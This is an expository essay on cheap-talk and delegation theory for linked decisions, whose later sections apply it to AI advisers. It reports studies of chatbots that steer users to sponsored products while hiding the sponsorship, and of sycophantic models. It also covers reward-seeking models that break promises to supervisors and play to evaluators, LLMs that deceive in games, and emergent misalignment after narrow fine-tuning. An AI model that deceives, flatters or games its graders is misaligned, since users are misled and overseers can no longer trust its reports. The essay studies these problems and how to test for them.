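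Suppose each product depends three-quarters on one attribute and one-quarter on the other. Ten managers agree with headquarters about the second product but want a far higher figure for the first, and an eleventh agrees about both. If headquarters keeps both decisions, it can believe only the eleventh manager, and Habermacher's formulas give an expected loss of 0.035 on each product. If it delegates the first product to the eleventh manager, the other ten have no reason to mislead headquarters, because their reports to headquarters now affect only the second product. The loss on that product falls to 0.008, while the loss on the first stays the same.

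Habermacher calls this an indirect informational gain because it improves the decision that the headquarters keeps. A direct gain arises when the new decision-maker learns more about the delegated issue than the headquarters would have. The indirect gain depends on Habermacher's assumption that decision-makers cannot pass on what others tell them. If the headquarters could share the ten managers' reports with the eleventh, the ten would again have a reason to distort their reports.

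Headquarters should sometimes keep both decisions even when managers have large biases. Habermacher proves this for the case where enough managers want both designs to be much higher. Such a manager can honestly report a high signal on one attribute and a low signal on the other, because reversing them would raise one design and lower the other. Her advice then serves as a ranking, which works only if one decision-maker hears it and controls both designs.

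He also finds that an adviser can be more credible when she knows less. Suppose a single manager agrees with the headquarters about the first product but wants the second product's figure to be 0.25 higher than the headquarters does. With the same weights as before, she can credibly report her signal about the first attribute if it is the only one she has seen, but her bias is too large for her to report the second credibly. If she has also seen a high signal on the second, she knows that both designs should be higher than the headquarters expects, and she will exaggerate the first attribute to compensate. The headquarters therefore does better if she never sees the second signal, even when that signal is free, provided it can observe which information she has collected.

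When information is costly, splitting the decisions can lead managers to collect less of it. With these weights, the first signal about an attribute is worth 0.0174 to a manager who reports to someone controlling both products. It is worth 0.0156 if that person controls only the product for which the attribute matters most, and 0.0017 if he controls only the other. A manager for whom the signal costs 0.017 would therefore acquire it only in the first case. Habermacher proves that when managers' biases are uniformly distributed and unknown in advance, and the cost of information is low enough, each separate decision-maker expects to learn less than a central one would. What each one learns is also more concentrated on his own product.

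Legislators face similar choices when lobbies have expertise in different areas. Kim and Rothenberg (2015), in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk and Delegation*, find that full revelation is possible only if each lobby agrees completely with the legislator about its own area. This is much more pessimistic than Battaglini's result, which allowed biases of any size when every adviser knew all the facts. When agreement is incomplete, lobbies reveal more if their preferences are closer to the legislator's and conflict less with one another's. The outcome is also sensitive to how much the legislator knows. Kim and Rothenberg use these results to predict when legislators will delegate to an expert.

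### Rules that tie decisions together

Fixing the budget is the simplest case of a more general commitment. In their working paper, Levy and Razin suggest that a decision-maker who faces a very biased adviser should commit to choosing only actions on a single line in the agreement direction, where the adviser's bias gives her no reason to lie. On a single issue, commitment does not help when the conflict is large. Levy and Razin doubt that politicians can make such commitments, because many leave office before they can benefit from a reputation for keeping promises. When a committee makes the decision, a lobby may also be unable to tell whether one member kept his word.

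For an adviser who wants the same excess on every project, a line in the agreement direction means a fixed total. Suppose N projects have independent needs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the firm fixes the total at N/2 and lets the manager divide it. Whatever her bias, she gives each project what it needs, shifted by the same amount across all projects to meet the total. The firm's loss per project is 1/(12N). With ten projects this is 0.008, compared with 0.015 for a ranking.

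With two such projects, the firm would never want to change the total after learning how the manager divided it, but with three it might. Suppose each project needs between $1 million and $2 million, and the firm has promised $4.5 million in all. The manager gives the second project $100,000 more than the first, and the third $800,000 more than the first. The first project must then need between $1 million and $1.2 million, since otherwise the third would need more than $2 million. On average, the three therefore need $4.2 million in total. The firm would like to take back $300,000, and a manager who expected that would divide the money differently.

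In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel recommends a fixed total of this kind when the decision-maker does not know the size of a constant bias. If the decision-maker does know it, a ceiling is better, because the adviser can spend less when the projects need little. In *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, Frankel (2016) shows that with constant biases, the best rule can be a ceiling on a weighted average of the actions. More generally, with many independent decisions, rules of this kind bring the decision-maker close to what he would get if he knew all the facts.

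It can make sense to limit an agent's choices even on issues where nobody disagrees. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocation*, studies an agent who divides a fixed amount of resources among several categories, subject to a minimum or maximum for each. The best limits may distort spending in categories that cause no conflict, to reduce the effect of conflict in others. For example, requiring a manager to spend a minimum on research leaves her less to spend on her own staff.

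#### One fact, two decisions

Tying two decisions together helps in a different way when a single fact determines both. *Multidimensional communication mechanisms* (Koessler and Martimort, 2008) assumes that this fact is uniformly distributed, that losses are squared and equally weighted, and that the decision-maker can commit to a rule but cannot pay the adviser. Suppose the size of a job, θ, determines both the budget and the schedule, and each should equal θ on its own scale from 0 to 1. The manager wants a budget that is 0.3 too high and has no bias about the schedule.

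If she sets both figures freely, she chooses θ + 0.3 and θ, and the firm loses 0.09. If the firm requires the figures to match, she sets both at θ + 0.15. The firm's loss falls to 0.045, because losses are squared and two errors of 0.15 therefore add up to less than one of 0.3. Upper limits reduce the loss in both cases, to 0.054 with the best separate limit on each decision and to 0.036 with matching figures and the best common limit.

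Koessler and Martimort (2012), in *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions*, show that the best rule is more complicated, because it lets the gap between the two actions vary with the adviser's choice. An adviser who wants higher actions than the decision-maker does can choose them, but she must then accept a gap that she dislikes. This discourages exaggeration without requiring any payment. The simpler rule does almost as well when the biases on the two issues are similar. Koessler and Martimort also prove that, under these assumptions, delegation always benefits the decision-maker if the biases differ. With a single issue, delegation has no value once the bias reaches 1/2.

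A separate finance office would lose this advantage. Koessler and Martimort find that two decision-makers who set their own rules and communicate privately with the adviser choose the same rules each would choose alone. In the example, that means separate limits and a loss of 0.054 instead of 0.036. Separation prevents the harmful spillover between correlated issues, but it also keeps the decision-makers from trading an error on one issue against an error on the other.

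#### Commitment on one issue only

Moroni's *Multi-dimensional communication with limited commitment* examines what a decision-maker can learn if she can commit to a rule for only one issue and must do what seems best on the others. If there is enough conflict on the issue covered by the rule, she can learn everything about the others.

For example, suppose a project needs either 10 or 14 months, and the manager always wants three months more than it needs. When the project needs 10 months, she wants 13, so she would rather say 14. She also wants $1 million more than the firm will give her, and $100,000 matters as much to her as one month. With squared losses, the lie reduces her loss on the schedule from 9 to 1. But if the firm has committed to cutting the budget by $40,000 whenever she says 14 months, the lie also raises her loss on the budget from 100 to 108.16, so she tells the truth.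 When the project needs 14 months, she accepts the cut, because saying 10 would hurt her far more.

If she wanted an extra $10 million instead, a cut of about $4,000 would be enough, because the further the budget is from the one she wants, the more she minds losing a little of it. The bias that made her a poor source of advice on the budget therefore lets the firm keep her honest about time with a small budget cut. The firm does not need to know the bias exactly, because the $40,000 cut works for any bias between $1 million and almost $5 million, whereas some of the earlier equilibria failed if the firm was wrong about a bias by a few per cent.

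Moroni's theorem assumes squared losses and a finite number of possible facts. It also assumes that each party's ideal action on an issue depends only on the fact for that issue and rises with it. The firm must still make the cut after hearing an honest report, even though the cut achieves nothing by then.

### Public and private advice

If different people make the decisions, the adviser can talk to each privately or to all at once. In the correlated example, private reports let the manager be honest about time. A public report would restore the spillover, because the finance office would use what she said about the schedule.

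Public advice can also be more credible than private advice. Koessler and Martimort consider an adviser who knows one uniformly distributed fact and cares equally about two decisions that depend on it. They show that what she can credibly tell each decision-maker in private depends on her bias towards him, while what she can say in public depends on the average of the two biases.

| Biases on the two decisions | Private advice | Public advice |
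|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.3 | Neither learns anything | She can reveal the fact as precisely as she likes |
| 0 and 0.4 | The first learns the fact, the second nothing | Both learn whether the fact is above or below 0.1 |
| 0 and 0.6 | The first learns the fact, the second nothing | Neither learns anything |

In the first row, any exaggeration that helps her with one decision-maker hurts her equally with the other. In the last two rows, the second decision-maker's presence makes her less credible to the first. These results extend a 1989 model by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, with only two possible facts and two possible actions for each decision-maker. They found that an adviser who can reveal the truth to both audiences in private can also do so in public, but the reverse does not always hold.

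Goltsman and Pavlov reach a similar conclusion in an earlier version of their article on multiple audiences. They find that, in a generalisation of Crawford and Sobel's model, some informative advice is possible in public whenever informative advice to both audiences is possible in private. The result does not hold in every model. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, adds a third possible type of adviser to Farrell and Gibbons's model and finds cases where only private advice is credible.

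Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, find that the adviser prefers private messages when her average bias is high, and public ones when it is low and the audiences are far enough apart. She can also combine the two, using a public statement to commit herself and private messages to adapt her advice to each audience.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that their results on rankings still hold if a different person decides each issue, as long as everyone hears the same message. A manager who spoke privately to each project's sponsor could tell all of them that their project came first.

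In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov ran laboratory experiments on advice given to more than one audience. They found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed how the adviser and the first audience communicated. As in experiments with one audience, advisers conveyed more information in games where the theory allowed an honest equilibrium than in games where it predicted only babbling.

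## AI systems advising on linked questions

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fits the theory's description of an adviser if it has information the user lacks, something biases its advice away from the user's interest, and the user draws conclusions about one question from its answer to another. A travel assistant on a booking site can meet all three conditions. It has data on every flight on offer, the site may earn more from some airlines than from others, and a traveller who is told that the cheap flights have tiring connections may decide both to fly direct and to spend more.

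Many uses of AI don't meet at least one of the theory's conditions. A programmer can run the code a model has written, so the model's assurance that it works is not cheap talk. When someone asks a single isolated question, there is no linked question that could make the answer more or less credible. The theory also assumes that the decision-maker knows the adviser's bias and that the adviser sends whatever message serves her best. Either assumption may be false when the adviser is a language model.

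### Where the bias comes from

The most obvious source of bias is a commercial instruction. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants. Each model's instructions suggested, but did not require, that it favour sponsoring airlines. A user then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The models rarely made false claims about the flights, but they often left facts out. When GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative, it did not disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time.

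People tend to follow such advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to persuade them, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the label, fewer than one in four participants noticed any bias, so most could not correct for it.

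Training for approval is another source of bias. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) finds that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more than other people did, even when the users mentioned manipulation or deception. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers higher and trusted the flattering model more. This bias has no fixed direction, because it favours whatever each user already thinks. For example, a model could side with both people in a quarrel if each consulted it separately.

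A subtler bias can come from reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to aim for high scores instead of the goal the grader is supposed to represent. Researchers call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it is aiming for.

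Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other's swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

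| Snapshot of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when its documents said the grader valued honesty, and much less honest when they said the opposite. Across 14 coding tests, Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend in style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. These results come from training snapshots, not a released product. If they carry over to advice, a model could be biased on every issue where its grader's preferences differ from the user's, and the user would usually know few of the grader's preferences.

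### How models talk when interests conflict

A bias matters less if models report it openly or dislike lying. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the role of the manager who advised on a single budget. Each model saw the state, its own bias b and the payoff rule, then wrote a message. The table shows how much the messages revealed, from 0 for babbling to 1 for the full truth. It omits Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format.

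| Bias | Most messages possible in equilibrium | Information revealed in that equilibrium | Information revealed by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically stated the true figure plus their bias, which is what the manager would say to a firm that believed every figure. This was neither the truth nor the equilibrium strategy. Whether the instructions stressed honesty or the model's own payoff made almost no difference.

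Users do better with this open exaggeration than with the equilibrium. At a bias of 0.12, the decision-maker's expected loss in the most informative equilibrium is 0.035. A user who took the model's figures at face value would lose 0.014, and one who subtracted 0.12 from them would lose nothing. The user needs only a rough idea of the bias. If it could be anything from 0 to 0.2, subtracting 0.1 would leave an expected loss of about 0.003, whereas some of the equilibria discussed earlier no longer hold if there is even slight doubt about the adviser's preferences.

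These results support the objection that language models don't play equilibrium strategies. They are weaker evidence about whether training has made the models honest, because an adviser in this experiment gained nothing by being vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues inferred what each message meant from the whole set of messages, which automatically removed any constant exaggeration. When a listener interprets messages this way, an adviser who reveals the state loses only b², while a vaguer adviser also loses from the listener's uncertainty.

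When told how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four models almost never did. This hint increased the model's own loss in 29 of 32 cases. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the experiment does not show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them. They also cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents trained in such a game revealed less as their bias grew, so a model that learned from the results of its own advice might behave more like the adviser in the theory.

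Models deceive in some games with conflicting interests. Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, tested four models in two such games. In one, a model could confess or deceive, and all four chose deception every time without being prompted to. In the other, a cheap-talk game, models that chose to deceive succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. That figure does not show how often the models attempted deception.

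Other experiments with cheap talk are mainly about coordination. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models share a pool of resources that each needed for private projects. If they claimed more than the pool contained, both got nothing. When their goals conflicted most, talking first raised their joint reward from 18.0% to 63.2% of the best possible. When their goals were fully compatible, it rose from 56.8% to 87.2%. The first case involves a conflict of interest, but the models' main difficulty was agreeing on a plan and carrying it out.

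In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had language models play four repeated games, ranging from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating, to Harmony, where interests largely coincide. When small models could exchange a sentence before each round, they changed their move from one round to the next 18.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% without messages. These figures measure how steadily the models played, and they are weak evidence about advice because neither player knew a fact that the other needed for a decision.

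### How a slant can spread through the user

Suppose the firm asks a language model, instead of the manager, how much money a project needs. As before, the needs for money and time have a correlation of 0.5, and the model overstates the need for money by one standard deviation. A firm that believes the figure will also revise its estimate of the time needed, by half as many standard deviations as its estimate of the money. On average, it will make the schedule half a standard deviation too long, although the model's answer covered only money.

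This spillover requires only a slanted answer and a trusting user. Experiments on sponsored advice have measured both, but Wu and colleagues and Salvi and colleagues did not test whether the slant affected users' beliefs about other issues, so the size of the spillover is a prediction.

To use the manager's trick of exaggerating the time to raise the budget, the model would also have to anticipate what the user will infer and adjust a neutral answer accordingly. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' game had only one issue, so it doesn't show whether models would do this. If a model just added its bias to each figure, its answer about time would be honest, and a user who asked about both issues would not need to infer one from the other.

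### How a flaw can spread through training

A flaw can also spread inside the model, even between unrelated topics. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they continued its training on a small, specialised set of examples, in this case 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

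In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers and tested them on 44 other prompts. Training on wrong answers in any field led to malicious, illegal or unethical replies to these prompts, while training on correct answers did not. One model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more of these replies than obviously wrong ones. A mild effect appeared when a quarter of the training answers were wrong for health advice, and when three-quarters were wrong for code.

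Narrow training can also make a model less honest. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, checked whether models under pressure contradicted their own answers to a neutral question. On one test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.1 for honesty after training on correct medical answers and 38.0 after training on wrong ones. In simulated training on user feedback, honesty also fell when only 10% of the users were biased, which suggests training for approval could have effects beyond flattery.

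The results for small amounts of bad data were less consistent. When Hu and colleagues mixed 1% wrong medical answers into ordinary training data, honesty fell by 25% in one model and 8% in another. On a second test, a model trained with 5% wrong answers deceived less often than one trained with none.

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two runs of each. Only two models showed the effect in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). However, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds it in OLMo 3 7B, which has about seven billion parameters. After that model was trained on wrong car, career or education advice, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned, up from less than 5%.

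The rest of the training data matters too. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on bad advice together with ordinary conversations. Only one showed a significant effect, with 18% of its answers misaligned. Together, these results suggest that training on bad advice affects a model's other answers more readily than training on bad code does, and that adding ordinary data can weaken the effect.

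Stopping the training earlier may help. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases where the effect appeared, stopping in time prevented it while preserving at least 90% of the task performance. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect with just 120 examples of secure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests caution about quick fixes. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to fix the models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

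Researchers still disagree about why the flaw spreads. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation. Training may strengthen a misaligned character the model had already learned to imitate, the model may infer an intent from the examples, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. Wang and colleagues support the first explanation. They found a pattern of internal activity that they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

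Because of emergent misalignment, a bad answer on one topic can be evidence against a model's answers on unrelated topics. In cheap talk, by contrast, a known bias on one issue does not make advice on another less credible unless something links the two. But the emergent misalignment experiments trained models on wrong advice or insecure code, and the effects of training a model to favour a sponsor might not spread in the same way.

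### Asking for comparisons

Rankings protected the firm because a bias that applied equally to every project did not change their order. The same reasoning may apply to flattery. If a model overpraises all of a writer's drafts by the same amount, its ratings are too high but its ranking can still be right. This is an inference from the theory, and it would fail if the model could tell which draft the writer liked best. Sponsorship is a harder problem because it favours one option over the others, which distorts the ranking.

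In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' flight experiment with ten open models. When they added a sentence to the user's message asking for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%.

The table accounts for only part of the drop, since simply asking for the cheapest acceptable flight lowered the rate to 2.4%. In Maier and colleagues' separate test of GPT-4o, the table did seem to matter, because the rate was 13% with the simpler request and zero with the table. Both requests were to choose by price, which the user could check. A patient comparing two treatments often has no such figure, so the success with flights may not extend to medical advice.

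Comparisons may also be more reliable than ratings when models judge other models' answers. Maier and colleagues had three models label the same 1,000 replies to the original request. The share that recommended the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge, but with all three judges the request for a table reduced it to less than 2%. Schreiber and Goldstein make a similar comparison to measure emergent misalignment. They subtract the average score of a model trained on insecure code from that of the same model trained on secure code, so the difference stays the same even if the judge marks every answer one point too low.

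These comparisons are between groups of answers that the judges had labelled or scored one at a time, so they do not establish that a judge is more accurate when it compares two answers side by side. A judge biased towards a certain style would still choose the wrong answer in some pairs.

### Asking several models

Two advisers can together reveal what neither would reveal alone, but only if their biases point in different directions. Models that work for the same sponsor do not meet this condition. Wu and colleagues found large differences in how often models favoured the sponsored flight, but the instruction pushed them all towards it. Salvi and colleagues used models from five developers and found no significant differences in how well they persuaded people. So a second chatbot on the same shop's website would probably promote the same books.

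Training models for approval creates a similar problem even when they have different operators. All 11 models in the study of flattery tended to take the user's side, so someone who asks several chatbots about a quarrel should not be very reassured when they agree. A better pair might be one model working for the seller and another working for the buyer, though this too is an inference from the theory.

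Shared mistakes also limit the value of extra opinions. Suppose each model's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, averaging ten estimates reduces the standard deviation to 0.32. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the same average only reduces it to 0.74, and adding more models can never bring it below about 0.71.

Agreement among Maier and colleagues' AI judges is hard to interpret and does not establish which judges were right. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini judged that 33% and 34% of the replies concealed the sponsorship, while gpt-oss-120b judged that 5% did. A user who consulted only the first two would have thought the second confirmed the first. But OpenAI developed all three models, so a shared developer does not explain why only two of them gave similar figures. When judging whether a reply praised the sponsored flight, GPT-4o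 and GPT-4o mini agreed less with each other than either did with gpt-oss-120b.

A second opinion is even less useful if the first adviser chose the evidence. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping assistant that asks customers a question before recommending a product. In 40 artificial cases, a model chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a question designed to favour it. A second model given the same information made the same choice as the first every time.

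Some evidence suggests that mixing different models can help. In Yao and colleagues' resource game, when goals conflicted most, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 together achieved 79.8% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 68.2% for pairs of GPT-5 mini and 63.7% for pairs of Sonnet. The different models may have complemented each other. However, they were negotiating with each other, not advising a user.

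### Asking separate questions

A user could ask the model each question in a separate conversation, so that it cannot see how the answers fit together. This resembles giving the budget to a finance office that never sees the report on the schedule, but it achieves less because the user knows both answers and can still draw conclusions from one about the other. A site's commercial instruction to the model also applies in every conversation. Separate conversations should therefore remove only the slant that depends on the model seeing both questions at once. This conclusion comes from the theory, not from an experiment with AI systems.

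Emergent misalignment is a flaw in the model, so using separate conversations would not protect a user from it. The models that Wang and colleagues trained on bad advice gave harmful replies to new prompts that contained none of that advice.

Users may benefit more from deciding which questions matter before the model does. In the shopping simulation, the targeted question led to a worse choice in 12 of the 24 cases where the sponsored product was not the best. In another version, the assistant's instructions mentioned the commercial incentive, but it still asked about both relevant product features in 39 of 40 cases, and the choices did not change. An adviser who must summarise may select the facts that suit her own priorities, and a customer who lists his criteria first gives her less opportunity to do so. Since the models in the flight experiments rarely stated false facts, he could also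 ask for the price, schedule and sponsorship of every option and choose for himself.

### Testing a model whose objectives are unknown

Language models are much easier to test than human advisers, because a tester can ask them thousands of questions with known answers. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used this method to estimate almost exactly how much the models exaggerated. A firm could give a model the facts of 100 finished projects and compare its estimates of money and time with what the projects needed. It could then correct for a steady bias in either without knowing the cause.

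Such tests can correct mistaken assumptions about a model's motives. In the flight experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Maier and colleagues varied the booking site's commission and the customer's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. Because the model's recommendations depended much more on the customer's wealth than on the commission, a user who expected it to act like a salesperson on commission would have misjudged when to distrust it.

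Test results can go out of date. Wu and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time. Maier and colleagues later measured 45%, and they suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

The tests can also give wrong results. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, one judge used up its allotted text on reasoning before answering, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of about 65%. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' original analysis scored GPT-5.5 as dividing the scale into two intervals, although 80% of its messages correctly named one of seven. They found the error by reading the messages.

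Reward-seeking is especially hard to test for, because a test also has a grader. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognised the setup as a test and chose the answer they expected the evaluator to prefer. This is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. A model that seeks approval could correctly answer every question with a known answer and still slant its advice where nobody can check it.

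A flaw may also appear only in certain contexts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that three common remedies for emergent misalignment reduced the problem, but that some misalignment still appeared in response to contextual triggers, including harmless prompts. A test that omitted those triggers would miss the remaining misalignment.

Examining a model's internal activity could give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model's answers still passed all their tests for misalignment. But they had found that pattern by studying models they already knew were misaligned, and a developer looking for an unknown bias would have no known examples to study.
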